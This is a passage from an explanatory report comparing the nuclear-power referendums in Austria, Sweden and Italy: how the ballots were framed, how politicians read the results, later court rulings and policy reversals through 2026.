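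Some of them probably did, but the threat also gave Socialists a reason to turn out and vote yes, or at least not to vote no. Kreisky wrote in his memoirs that his own voters had been slow to mobilise and that the defeat would have been catastrophic without his intervention. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE reached a similar conclusion in *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, which cites a 1980 survey in which opponents of the plant who would not vote in a second referendum were mostly Socialists unwilling to defy their party. Neither source is neutral, since Kreisky was defending his tactics and PLAGE wanted to show that the country had rejected the reactor on its merits.

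The regional figures also count against the popular explanation. In Vorarlberg, the Socialists had won 35.6 per cent of the vote at the 1975 election, but only 15.6 per cent of voters said yes to Zwentendorf. Many Socialist voters there must have voted against a plant their own chancellor supported, or stayed at home. Party loyalty therefore seems to have mattered unusually little in the province that tipped the result.

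Kreisky offered his resignation after the vote, but his party refused it and gave him wider powers. In May 1979 the Socialists won 51 per cent of the vote, their best result ever. About 2.4 million people voted for them, against fewer than 1.6 million who had voted for the plant, though turnout was also much higher. So the country as a whole was not rejecting Kreisky when it voted no in November. The election result doesn't rule out that opposition to him decided the referendum, since the margin was so thin that half a per cent of the voters changing sides was enough to swing it, and anyone who voted no to hurt him could have voted against him again in May and lost.

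Bayer gives more weight to the role of the People's Party. The party told its supporters to follow their conscience, and only Taus came out clearly for a no. Many conservatives who favoured nuclear power then stayed at home because nobody they trusted was asking them to vote for it. Low turnout in many districts that the party dominated fits this account. If it is right, the opposition's silence did more to defeat the plant than Kreisky's talk of resigning.

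### What the ban says

Kreisky took the defeat calmly. On the night of the count he told Fischer that a narrow no was better than a narrow yes, which would have troubled the party until the election. But because of the legal gap in the ballot, the company that owned the plant could still go to court to demand its operating licence. Kreisky therefore proposed a law to prevent this, and parliament passed it unanimously on 15 December 1978.

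This law, the Atomsperrgesetz, banned nuclear plants outright, though some accounts say the ban applied only until the people had voted again. As printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt (1978), the official law gazette, it has two short paragraphs. The first forbids building plants in Austria that generate electricity by nuclear fission for the energy supply, and forbids operating any that already exist. The second makes the federal government responsible for carrying out the law. Neither sets an expiry date or mentions another referendum.

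The other reading probably comes from a later promise. The People's Party wanted to write the ban into the constitution, but after long negotiations the three parties settled on a resolution, which parliament passed unanimously on 5 December 1979. *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie* (Heindl, Köck and Resch, 1985) quotes the resolution, in which parliament held that the ban should change only after a new referendum on a bill passed by a two-thirds majority. Because such a resolution only states an opinion, the Atomsperrgesetz remained an ordinary law that a simple majority could have repealed at any time.

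The owner sued the state for 7.2 billion schillings, or about half a billion euros, arguing that the ban amounted to expropriation. The local court in Tulln rejected the claim, reasoning that the company had never held the licence to start the reactor and so had lost no right. A higher court thought the ban had destroyed the substance of the company's property, and found it arbitrary to forbid fission for electricity but not, for example, for heating. It asked the Constitutional Court to strike the ban down. In VfGH (1983), the Constitutional Court upheld the ban, holding that it had only narrowed the ways in which the owner could produce energy and had violated neither property rights nor equality.

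### The search for a second vote

The ban rested on an ordinary law and a promise, so the plant's supporters had good reason to keep the plant ready to operate. Before the referendum, its managers had estimated that this would cost 32 to 55 million schillings a month. In 1980 the unions led a citizens' petition to repeal the ban, whose demand appears in the Nationalrat's *Volksbegehren betreffend die Aufhebung des Atomsperrgesetzes vom 15. Dezember 1978* (1980). An Austrian petition obliges parliament to debate a proposal but, unlike a Swiss popular initiative, does not lead to a referendum. The People's Party started a counter-petition against nuclear power, but it attracted less support than the party had hoped.

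A parliamentary subcommittee then examined eight safety problems at Zwentendorf and declared all of them solved except the waste. In February 1985 the Soviet Union offered to take Austria's spent fuel, and Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, judged that the time had come. His government had set a deadline of 31 March 1985, after which the owner would be free to dispose of the plant.

The motion that Heindl and colleagues introduced on 6 March 1985 was much better drafted than the 1978 law because it set out what would follow from either result, leaving politicians nothing to interpret. It proposed a special referendum on the question "Do you consent to the peaceful use of nuclear energy in Austria?", again with the start-up of Zwentendorf in brackets. A yes would have repealed the ban automatically, while a no would have raised it to constitutional rank and obliged the owner to sell or reuse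 the plant as profitably as possible.

Parliament voted on 21 March 1985, after several hours of debate. Franz Köck, one of the motion's sponsors, told the house that more than 350 nuclear plants were operating worldwide and that nothing catastrophic had happened at any of them. The vote was 91 to 90 in favour, about 30 votes short of the two-thirds majority the motion needed. The People's Party voted against it as a bloc, though several of its leading figures had spoken up for nuclear power and one had publicly asked for such a referendum. The party had demanded that the whole government sponsor the bill, but the Freedom Party, the Socialists' small coalition partner, refused. The owner gave up and began selling the fuel and the equipment. By the end the plant had cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly one billion euros.

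### Where the consensus came from

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded thirteen months after Köck's speech. Within days of learning how bad the accident was, Sinowatz, both main candidates for the presidency and the mayor of Vienna declared that Zwentendorf would never open. Since then, no major party has seriously tried to bring nuclear power back. Opposition to it has become part of how Austrians see their country, including in its disputes with neighbouring countries over their reactors.

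Many Austrians trace this attitude to the referendum. The conservation group Naturschutzbund describes the vote as a clear rejection of nuclear power despite expensive propaganda. Bayer calls this story a myth. On his account, the protest movement largely disappeared after 1978 because the referendum had been its last common task. Most polls then moved towards starting the plant, although the 1980 survey cited by PLAGE still found a narrow majority against. The Socialists even began to cite foreign reactors near the border as proof that the technology was safe, although the movement had attacked those reactors as a danger. Bayer argues that the 1985 attempt failed because the parties couldn't agree on who would take the credit or the blame, and he finds no sign that public pressure stopped it. After Chernobyl, the same politicians presented the 1978 vote as a wise nation's decision to say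 no. Bayer adds that the story was welcome in 1986, when revelations about the wartime past of the presidential candidate Kurt Waldheim had shaken Austria's picture of itself.

He is convincing about public opinion. The country split 50.5 to 49.5, and six years later a parliamentary majority voted to reopen the question, so there was no consensus at the referendum or in the years that followed. But he underrates how the vote changed the procedure for lifting the ban. From the first debates after the referendum, both big parties accepted that only another referendum could reverse the result, and in 1979 they added the two-thirds requirement. If they had treated the ban like any other law, the votes of the 91 deputies in March 1985 would have been enough to repeal it. Some of those deputies might have refused to repeal it without a new referendum, but that would mean they still felt bound by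 the first one.

The vote kept the reactor shut through seven years in which the country might well have opened it, and Chernobyl then made the result popular. The no needed both to last. Sweden and Switzerland also had anti-nuclear movements in 1986, but their reactors were already operating, with staff, owners and customers, and they kept them running. Austria had no working plant to close and no electricity to replace. Agreement was also easier because the owner had written the plant off in 1985.

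In 1999 parliament made the ban harder to undo by passing a constitutional act, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999). A citizens' petition, the Nationalrat's *Volksbegehren „Atomfreies Österreich“* (1998), had called for raising the Atomsperrgesetz to constitutional rank, much as the failed motion of 1985 would have done after a second no. The act forbids plants that produce any kind of energy by fission, which closes the gap for heating that the higher court had noticed in the old law. It also bans nuclear weapons from Austrian soil, restricts the transport of fissile material, and requires a law to compensate people in Austria for damage from a nuclear accident, if possible at the expense of the foreign operators responsible.

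The act does not provide for another referendum. Changing it takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, and according to Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*, a partial change to the constitution goes to a popular vote only if a third of the members of either house demand one. Without that demand, parliament could legally lift the ban without asking the voters.

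## What did Swedish voters decide in 1980?

Sweden's referendum of 23 March 1980 gave voters three options, called Lines 1, 2 and 3. All three included an eventual end to nuclear power, and none won a majority. The vote was advisory and the ballot was open to interpretation, so parliament had to decide what the voters had meant. After the vote, Sweden doubled its number of reactors, and its government now wants to build more.

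### Why the parties asked

Sweden's parties, like Austria's, agreed on nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, and parliament approved thirteen reactors as late as May 1975. But the Centre Party, a non-socialist party with roots among farmers, had turned against nuclear power in 1973. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, promised before the 1976 election to start no more reactors and to close the existing ones by 1985, according to *Opposition to nuclear power*, a history by the state-owned power company Vattenfall. The Social Democrats lost office for the first time in 44 years and Fälldin became prime minister, but his coalition partners, the Conservatives and the Liberals, wanted the reactors.

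Zetterberg (1980), in *The Swedish Public and Nuclear Energy*, described the referendum as a last resort. (Zetterberg worked at the polling institute Sifo, which did some of its nuclear surveys for an industry group.) A commission of politicians and experts couldn't agree on an energy policy. The coalition broke up over nuclear waste in 1978, and the Liberals formed a minority government, which proposed twelve reactors with the Social Democrats' support. In January 1979, Left Party Communist deputies asked parliament for a referendum (Werner, Marklund and colleagues, 1979), but the Social Democrats did not yet want one.

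The Social Democrats changed their minds about holding a referendum after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In a campaign speech, *Energi för en säker och trygg framtid*, their leader, Olof Palme (1980), said the party had always promised to reconsider nuclear power if anything changed its view of the risks. He argued that a proper study of the accident would not be ready before the September election, so the party had to accept a referendum out of respect for people who cared deeply about the question. But *The Referendum*, by the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, says the party changed its position overnight because it was thinking of the election.

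Both accounts may be true. Zetterberg thought the Social Democrats and Liberals would have lost votes if reactors had been an election issue, and called Palme's move astute. Fälldin's coalition still won in September, with a majority of one seat.

Conservatives also wanted to be done with the issue. *Efter folkomröstningen*, an editorial in Svensk Tidskrift written just before the vote, complained that nuclear power had paralysed Swedish politics for nearly seven years while the economy declined. The journal wanted politicians to tell the people that they had now decided, and then get back to work. But it worried about losing, and warned that democracy would not survive if the people chose to flee from reality.

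### How two options became three

The party leaders wrote the three lines in December 1979, and parliament put them into law the following month. The table summarises the ballot texts and the final count from the official report on the vote, Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980).

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Conservatives | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Communists, Christian Democrats |
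| Reactors in use | At most 12 | At most 12 | At most 6 |
| End of nuclear power | As fast as jobs and prosperity allow | As fast as jobs and prosperity allow | Within ten years |
| Who should own the plants | Not mentioned | State and municipalities | Not mentioned |
| Votes | 904,968 | 1,869,344 | 1,846,911 |
| Share | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

Six reactors were running, four were ready to start and two were under construction. Under Lines 1 and 2, Sweden would use all twelve, build no more, and close them in an order based on safety. Under Line 3, it would never have started the other six. Line 3 would also have banned uranium mining, reprocessing spent fuel and exporting reactors.

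The Line 2 ballot paper had the same text as Line 1's on the front and differed only on the back. Line 2 promised to save energy, develop renewable sources, study the safety of each reactor and set up a committee with local members at every plant. It would have prevented direct electric heating in new permanent homes. The state and municipalities would own nuclear plants and other large power stations built in future, and taxes would take the excess profits from hydropower.

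Public ownership was the most obvious disagreement, but Zetterberg considered it minor in practice. Palme himself said that the public already owned most of the nuclear industry, and he claimed that the Conservative leader, Gösta Bohman, had accepted the ownership clause during the autumn negotiations.

Folkkampanjen says that there were originally two options, a slow stop and a quick stop, and that the Social Democrats added a second slow stop to split the vote when public opinion clearly favoured the quick one.

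This charge has two problems. Sifo's polls had the opponents of nuclear power ahead by 44 to 41 per cent in September 1979, but behind by 37 to 48 in December, when the leaders wrote the lines. And splitting the slow stop in two divided its supporters' votes, which nearly let Line 3 finish first. The manoeuvre could have helped only if many Social Democrats would have refused to vote for a plan they shared with the Conservatives, which is quite possible. Zetterberg thought the split spared both parties the embarrassment of campaigning together and probably made the campaign for the reactors more vigorous.

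Palme's own explanation was that he didn't believe the Conservatives. Line 1 promised a phase-out, but some of its leading supporters openly wanted to keep building reactors, and he accused them of sailing under a false flag. Line 2 had published a plan on 13 February with measures for each five-year period, and he challenged Line 1 to produce one too. His suspicion seems well founded, though it fits the electoral explanation just as well. A Social Democrat worried about reactors could vote for Line 2 and still feel it was a vote to get rid of them.

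### What voters could not choose

The ballot had no option to keep nuclear power indefinitely, which Bergenäs, in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, calls a major flaw. No major party officially wanted a permanent nuclear programme, but prominent people did, including Hans Blix, who had recently been foreign minister. Zetterberg pointed out that the nuclear industry had therefore lost before the vote, defeated by the politicians who wrote the options rather than by the voters.

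The ballot also had no option for closing the reactors at once. Palme teased Line 3 about this, since its slogan was "no to nuclear power" but it would have kept six reactors running for up to ten years. According to Zetterberg, the wording on both sides was a concession to the large minorities in every party who disagreed with their leaders. As a result, voters with quite different aims had to choose the same line. Someone who wanted twelve reactors permanently and someone who wanted them gone by 2005 might both have voted for Line 1 or Line 2.

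### One count, several answers

Turnout was 75.6 per cent. Of those who voted, 157,103 people, or 3.3 per cent, cast blank ballots, which counted as valid votes. How one interprets the result depends on which lines one adds together.

| Question | Lines counted | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|
| Which line did most people choose? | Line 2 | 39.1% |
| Should Sweden complete and use twelve reactors? | Lines 1 and 2 | 58.1% |
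| Should it develop renewable energy and save more? | Lines 2 and 3 | 77.8% |
| Should nuclear power end eventually? | All three | 96.7% |

(Adding the rounded shares of Lines 1 and 2 gives 58.0 per cent, the figure in many accounts.)

Line 2 beat Line 3 by only 22,433 votes. If 11,217 people had switched from Line 2 to Line 3, Line 3 would have come first, and newspapers could have reported that Sweden had chosen to close its reactors within ten years. Yet Lines 1 and 2 together would still have had 57.8 per cent of the vote. Line 3 also came first in 14 of the 24 counties, including Stockholm, but Lines 1 and 2 together had more votes than Line 3 in every county except the island of Gotland.

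The case for adding Lines 1 and 2 is strong, at least on whether to start the remaining reactors, because they gave the same answer in the same words. The government had also treated them as one side before the vote, giving each 8 million kronor for the campaign and Line 3 16 million. The law required a completely safe method of storing nuclear waste, and Folkkampanjen reports that the government decided beforehand that a certain method would satisfy the law if Lines 1 and 2 together beat Line 3. Folkkampanjen reasonably objected that a vote could not make a storage method safe, but the decision shows that ministers planned to add the two lines together whichever line finished first. Zetterberg still expected that some Line 3 supporters would have disputed the sum if their line had won the most votes.

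Voters could not rank the lines, but the count allows a good guess at which of any two would have won a direct contest. If Line 1 had not been on the ballot and its voters had chosen between the other two, Line 3 would have needed more than 51 per cent of them to win. It is hard to believe that half the voters for the Conservatives' plan preferred closing every reactor within ten years. Without Line 3, Line 1 would have needed 76 per cent of Line 3's voters to beat Line 2. Some Centre Party voters may have disliked public ownership enough to switch to Line 1, but the Communists and Social Democrats who had voted for Line 3 presumably did not. Line 2 would therefore probably have beaten either rival, which is a better argument for it than its narrow lead.

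The largest figure, 96.7 per cent, is much weaker evidence. It includes everyone who marked one of the three lines, none of which allowed a vote against a phase-out. If Palme was right about Line 1, many of its 904,968 voters did not want one. The 77.8 per cent who chose Lines 2 or 3 voted for more detailed promises to replace nuclear power, but some may have voted mainly for the reactors or for their party. The result therefore settles whether Swedes would accept twelve reactors for a while, but does little to show how many wanted nuclear power to end.

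### How people read the result at the time

Foreign observers mostly saw a victory for nuclear power. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum written for the US Treasury on 4 April, reported that Swedes had voted by 53 to 39 per cent to accept an expansion from six reactors to as many as twelve. The 39 is Line 3's share, rounded up, but the 53 should be 58. An American newspaper had printed the correct figure two days after the vote, so an early count doesn't explain the error, which may be a typo. It understates the majority and doesn't affect the CIA's conclusion. More seriously, the CIA left out that both of the lines it had added together also promised to end nuclear power.

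The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* was more cautious. It suggested that the real news might be that nearly 40 per cent had chosen the strictest option in a country that depended heavily on imported oil and already had reactors. It also mentioned talk that a strong result in Sweden might lead Austria to vote again on Zwentendorf.

Sweden's party leaders had promised to respect the result. The promise mattered most for Fälldin, who had returned as prime minister and supported Line 3. According to the CIA, his party said it would abide by the vote but watch the expansion closely for safety problems. Because Line 2 had come first, the Social Democrats were already demanding that one of its supporters become energy minister. The CIA concluded that the referendum had failed to take nuclear power out of politics. Forty-two years later, the issue helped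 bring down another Social Democratic government.

### From 2010 to no date at all

In June 1980 parliament decided, on the basis of the referendum, that Sweden would use all twelve reactors and close them by 2010. The 2010 date came from Line 2's campaign plan, which had the last plants closing between 2000 and 2010, and from Palme's estimate that a reactor could run safely for about 25 years. The last two of the twelve started up in 1985. The date was not on any of the ballot papers, and parliament treated the timetable of a line that received 39 per cent of the vote as the result of the whole referendum. This was a sensible compromise between Lines 1 and 3, made by politicians rather than voters.

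The promises on the back of Line 2's ballot paper were kept less fully. Folkkampanjen cited the votes for Lines 2 and 3 to argue that parliament should have limited electric heating. Instead, the use of electric heating in new homes grew greatly, mostly under governments led by the Social Democrats, and this made the reactors harder to replace.

The accident at Chernobyl in 1986 gave opponents of nuclear power another chance. In 1988 parliament set dates for closing the first two reactors, one at Barsebäck in 1995 and one at Ringhals in 1996. The energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called the decision "irrevocable". But industry and the unions objected to the cost, and in 1991 the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Centre Party agreed to drop both dates.

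In 1997 the Social Democrats made a new agreement with the Centre and Left parties. Parliament abolished the 2010 deadline and ordered the closure of both reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. The CIA had guessed in 1980 that the plant's crowded surroundings would make it an early target for closure. The first reactor closed on 30 November 1999 and the second in 2005. Sweden was still officially phasing out nuclear power, but without a deadline there was no way to judge whether it was behind schedule. Vattenfall's history cites the referendum as the basis for the June 1980 decision but not for any later ones.

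### Building again

The referendum came up again in February 2009, when Fredrik Reinfeldt's centre-right government announced that companies could replace old reactors with new ones at the existing sites, up to a total of ten. Even the Centre Party, which was part of the government, agreed. Reinfeldt said he did not feel bound by the 1980 vote, because it had given no guidance on how to replace the electricity from nuclear power.

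This was only partly fair. Under Lines 2 and 3, energy saving and renewable sources were to take over, though neither line specified how much of each or by when. Reinfeldt could have made a better argument from the ballot text, but only for running the old reactors longer. Lines 1 and 2 had tied the phase-out to what jobs and prosperity would allow, so a government could keep saying that the time had not yet come. Both lines also limited Sweden to the twelve reactors that already existed or were under construction, so even replacing them one for one broke the promise on the ballot paper.

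Bergenäs thinks the advisory status of the vote may have helped governments avoid planning a phase-out at all. By 2009 far more Swedes supported nuclear power than opposed it, so governments also had little to fear from voters. Parliament passed the change in June 2010 by 174 votes to 172. In 2016 parties from both sides, including the Greens, agreed to keep the rule of ten.

None of this produced a new reactor. The government had refused to subsidise any, and between 2015 and 2020 the owners of four old reactors decided to close them because they were losing money. That left Sweden with six reactors, the same number as on the day of the vote. Politicians had ordered only two of the six closures.

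Parliament went further under the centre-right government that took office in 2022. In November 2023 it removed the limit of ten reactors and the rule that new ones must be built at existing sites, with effect from January 2024. In May 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for companies that build reactors. Each reversal since 1997 has gone through parliament without a second referendum. In Austria, by contrast, both big parties held after 1978 that only the voters could undo their decision. The three-way ballot may explain the difference, because no Swedish politician could be accused of overturning a plain yes or no. But the Swedes also had working reactors to defend, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ballot.

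In June 2026 the government decided to take a 60 per cent stake in Videberg Kraft, a company that plans to build three small reactors near Ringhals, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). The government called this the next big step for new nuclear power in Sweden (Regeringskansliet, *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige*, 2026). Line 2's voters may now get the publicly owned nuclear plants they asked for, but these would be new reactors, which the same ballot paper ruled out.

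In August, the private Swedish reactor developer Blykalla also applied to build a plant at Untra, in the municipality of Tierp (Regeringskansliet, *Ännu en ansökan om etablering av ny kärnkraft*, 2026). The old rule would have prevented this because Untra has no reactors.

The state is also considering how to reassure investors who remember earlier changes in policy. Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026) presents an official inquiry's proposal for new compensation for nuclear plants closed by political decisions. If parliament adopts the proposal, a future majority could still order a phase-out, with or without a referendum, but might have to pay compensation.

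On 29 November, after the September 2026 election, four centre-right parties published an agreement to form a coalition and keep the outgoing government's strong focus on nuclear power, according to *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026).

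## Why did Italy vote against nuclear power twice, and is it now returning to it?

Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in November 1987 and dropped its plans for new ones after another in June 2011. In both referendums, voters could only repeal particular legal provisions, not vote on whether the country should use nuclear power, so politicians had to decide what the results meant. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to bring nuclear power back, and the government and its critics disagree about whether the earlier votes allow it.

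### Three narrow questions

The small Radical Party was calling for a referendum on nuclear power by the late 1970s, but the Constitutional Court blocked an attempt to hold one in 1981. The judges thought the proposed repeal would break Italy's commitment under the Euratom treaty, through which European countries promote nuclear energy together.

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the authorities advised Italians to avoid fresh milk and leafy vegetables. Environmental groups, the Greens, the Communist youth organisation and other left-wing parties started a new campaign against nuclear power. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the governing Socialists and the opposition Communists had both traditionally favoured nuclear power but now backed the campaign. The Christian Democrats, the largest governing party, feared losing votes and told their supporters to follow their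 conscience.

This time the Constitutional Court allowed the vote because the questions concerned only domestic matters, as it recalled in *Judgment No. 28 of 2011*. Campaigners therefore had reason to keep their proposals modest, since they could only repeal laws and had to avoid the treaty. On 8 and 9 November 1987, 65.1 per cent of the electorate voted on three provisions, according to Cabiddu's *La forza giuridica del referendum* (2026).

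| What the law provided | Yes to repeal |
|---|---|
| A committee of ministers could choose a plant's site if local authorities did not agree on one | 80.57% |
| Local authorities received payments for hosting nuclear or coal plants | 79.71% |
| Enel, the state electricity company, could take part in nuclear plants abroad | 71.86% |

A supporter of nuclear power could have voted yes to all three, for instance if they wanted local councils to have a veto and thought the payments were bribes. The second question also covered payments for plants that weren't nuclear. But after Chernobyl most people treated the ballot as a verdict on nuclear power. The lower yes vote on Enel's foreign business suggests that some voters considered the questions separately.

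The repeals did not require any plant to close, and they left the government free to build a new one wherever the local authorities agreed. Ministers nevertheless closed the Latina plant, stopped construction at Montalto di Castro and, in 1990, ordered the permanent closure of the last two plants, Caorso and Trino. Italian politicians therefore did much more than the ballot demanded, whereas Swedish politicians did less than any of the three options on their ballot had promised. The least popular of the three Italian repeals was also the first to lose its effect, in 2006, when Enel, by then partly privatised, bought control of the company that ran Slovakia's reactors.

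### A ballot question with a comma in it

In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government decided to return to nuclear power. His minister Claudio Scajola called the earlier closures a "€50 billion mistake", according to World Nuclear News' *Italy says no*. A decree that June added the construction of nuclear plants to the national energy strategy. A law of July 2009 required the government to write rules for choosing sites and licensing reactors, which it did in February 2010. Enel and the French company EDF proposed four large reactors.

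In April 2010 the opposition party Italia dei Valori, led by the former prosecutor Antonio Di Pietro, proposed a referendum, and it then collected the required 500,000 signatures (World Nuclear News' *Italy can hold nuclear referendum* (2011) describes the procedure). The Constitutional Court ruled the question admissible on 12 January 2011.

The question asked voters to repeal about 70 provisions. The text to be deleted included the words "for" and "same" and a single comma. The campaigners had to be this selective because the same laws also covered radioactive waste and the retired plants, and they wanted to keep those rules. The judges accepted the list because all the provisions served to make new plants possible, so voters could sensibly answer with one yes or no.

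The Constitutional Court also abandoned its view of 1981 and held that Euratom does not oblige any country to build nuclear plants or keep them running. The 2010 decree had repealed the 1962 and 1975 laws on nuclear plants. The judges said these laws would not come back into force if voters struck out that part of the decree, since repealing a repeal does not revive the original law.

### The government tries to cancel the vote

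The accident at Fukushima began two months later, on 11 March 2011. The government suspended its nuclear programme by emergency decree on 31 March, then proposed an amendment repealing all the provisions on the ballot. Parliament passed it in May. There would normally be no referendum once there was nothing left to repeal. According to Blitz quotidiano, Berlusconi hoped to avoid a vote until fear over Fukushima had died down.

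But the new law left open the possibility of nuclear power. One paragraph stated that Italy would not go ahead with its nuclear programme, in order to gather more scientific evidence on safety. Another required the government to adopt a new energy strategy within twelve months and did not exclude nuclear power from it.

A 1978 judgment had already established that parliament cannot stop a referendum by rewriting a law while keeping its basic purpose, because popular sovereignty would then exist only in appearance. In early June, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, which checks referendum requests, applied this rule. It found that the government still intended to allow nuclear power, so it moved the referendum to the two new paragraphs. The Constitutional Court approved the change in *Sentenza 174/2011* on 7 June, five days before voting began.

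Under the literal wording of the final question, opponents of nuclear power had to vote yes to repealing a paragraph that said Italy would not go ahead with it. The title on the ballot made the choice clearer by describing the paragraphs up for repeal as new rules "permitting" nuclear electricity production.

### Why supporters of nuclear power stayed at home

No repeal vote had met Italy's turnout quorum in over a decade, so supporters of nuclear power had good reason to abstain. Italy's bishops had used this tactic successfully in the 2005 vote on embryo research. Berlusconi urged people not to vote, and several of his ministers did the same. Representatives of universities and scientific institutions asked people to skip the nuclear ballot.

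It can work only if the yes side is smaller than half the electorate. In June 2011 it was slightly bigger. There were 25,643,652 yes votes and 1,622,090 no votes in an electorate of about 50.4 million, so the result would have been valid even if every no voter had stayed at home. Turnout was 54.79 per cent. (Cabiddu's figure of 57.01 per cent seems to leave out Italians living abroad.)

The yes side won 94.05 per cent of the valid votes, but this exaggerates how united the country was, since many supporters of nuclear power presumably followed the advice to abstain. The share of the whole electorate that voted yes, about 51 per cent, is a better measure. By comparison, less than a third of Austria's electorate voted against Zwentendorf in 1978.

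Voters also answered three other questions that day. One was about private companies' role in water and other local services, another was about water charges, and the third was about a law that excused the prime minister and other ministers from attending their own criminal trials. Blitz quotidiano thought the government had tried to remove the nuclear question mainly to keep turnout down on the trial question. Italians can refuse individual ballot papers, but most people who came answered everything, and all four repeals passed. The results therefore can't show how many came because of reactors, water or Berlusconi, whose coalition had just lost badly in local elections. Di Pietro, whose party had a strong interest in hurting Berlusconi, said that people had simply judged the concrete questions.

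Berlusconi conceded before the polls closed, saying that Italy would have to "say goodbye to nuclear power".

### How long does a repeal bind parliament?

One of the water questions soon led to the most important ruling on this point. The law that voters repealed had restricted local authorities' right to award public services to their own companies without competitive bidding. Twenty-three days after the result was officially published, the government issued a decree that copied much of the old law, in places word for word. The decree left out water, and its title presented it as adapting the rules to the referendum. Six regions challenged it.

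The Constitutional Court struck down the decree in *Sentenza 199/2012*. According to Ferri's *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore*, this was the first time it had overturned a law for reviving what voters had repealed. The judges held that parliament may still legislate on the subject but may not restore the repealed rules, either openly or in substance. A new law counts as a revival if it changes neither the guiding principles of the old one nor the essential content of its provisions.

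The ban stops parliament from cancelling the people's decision until either the "political framework" or the "factual circumstances" have changed enough to justify it. It has no fixed duration, and the judges did not define either expression. They did not need to in this case, because so little can change in 23 days.

Campaigners who win a referendum cannot easily enforce this rule themselves. In 1997 the Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint from the organisers of an earlier referendum, because their official role had ended with the vote. The regions could sue in 2011 because the decree also reduced their powers.

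### The law of September 2026

The Chamber of Deputies approved Giorgia Meloni's nuclear bill by 155 votes to 86 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate gave it final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51, with 7 abstentions. The bill then still needed the president's signature and official publication, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026).

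It is an enabling law, in which parliament sets aims and principles and the government writes the detailed rules. The government has twelve months after the law takes effect to issue its decrees. It must consult parliamentary committees but need not follow their advice. It also needs an agreement with representatives of the regions and local authorities.

The Senato della Repubblica's *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (2026) covers the whole life of a nuclear plant, from testing and siting to dismantling, as well as fuel production, waste disposal, fusion, and nuclear power for ships. A single permit from the energy ministry will replace all other approvals except environmental assessments. The permit can also override local planning rules and serve as a step toward expropriating land.

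The law does not authorise any plant. The decrees must settle which types of reactor Italy will allow, how companies and officials choose sites, and what financial support the state will offer. The government must also decide whether to set up an independent safety authority. Greenpeace, WWF and two other environmental groups called the law an "empty box". The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, expects the first plants in 2033 or 2034, but the law sets no date for them.

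Italy may find it harder to agree on where to put nuclear waste than on whether to build reactors. It still has no national storage site for its existing waste because none of the places judged suitable will take it. Trino, which has one of the old plants, volunteered but then withdrew.

### Does it override the two votes?

The 2026 law resembles the programme that campaigners set out to repeal in 2011. In both cases parliament passed an enabling law that left the detail to government decrees, and several of the instructions to the government are almost the same.

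| Subject | Laws of 2009 and 2010 | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign approvals | Italy accepts reactor approvals from members of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and partner countries | Decrees must provide for recognising approvals from the same two groups |
| Public information | A campaign on nuclear energy, especially "its safety and value for money" | A campaign on nuclear energy, especially its safety and sustainability |
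| Host areas | Compensation for residents, businesses and local authorities | Possible compensation, at the developers' expense |
| Dismantling | A fund for closing plants | Financial guarantees, possibly through one or more funds |

Parliament repealed the older provisions in May 2011, so voters struck out only the two paragraphs that replaced them. This does little to help the government defend the 2026 law, because the Constitutional Court had said before the vote that the question was meant to keep nuclear power out of Italy's energy supply. That law has the opposite purpose. If it were challenged, the government would probably have to argue that circumstances have changed since the vote.

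The government defends the bill by arguing that today's reactors are not comparable with the technology Italians gave up. Its explanatory report to parliament, published with the bill in the Camera dei deputati's *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (2025), quotes the 2012 judgment and describes small modular reactors and "advanced third generation" designs as a leap in safety and efficiency. It also promises a clean break with the old first- and second-generation plants.

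Cabiddu, a professor of public law at the Politecnico di Milano, rejected this argument before a Senate committee in July 2026. She pointed out that small reactors still split atoms and leave radioactive waste, and that many are still experimental. In her view, calling nuclear power "sustainable" does not make it different. She did not object to research or, in principle, to fusion, which voters had not rejected.

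She is right about the technology, at least for the 2011 vote. The 1987 vote concerned Italy's old plants, but the reactors that Enel and EDF wanted to build in 2009 were French EPRs, which the industry already classed as advanced third generation. The new law requires the best available technology, "including" modular designs, so it doesn't restrict Italy to small reactors. A developer could in principle apply to build much the same reactors that voters stopped in 2011.

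The government has a better case on politics and energy supply. Italians have elected three new parliaments since 2011, Russia's invasion of Ukraine has shown the danger of depending on imported gas, and Italy has committed to net zero carbon emissions by 2050. The government's report includes a scenario in which nuclear power meets 11 to 22 per cent of electricity demand by then. Meloni also argues that Italy imports nuclear electricity from its neighbours but cannot produce its own, though this was also true in 2011.

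Cabiddu answers that a new government does not amount to a new political framework if the public still feels the same way. She also thinks that both the politics and the facts must have changed. The wording of the judgment suggests that one sufficiently important change is enough, because it protects a repeal when neither has changed, and Ferri's title also has "or" between the two. The government can cite several changes from the past fifteen years, so the Constitutional Court would probably uphold the law, although it has never decided a case with such a long gap between the referendum and the new law.

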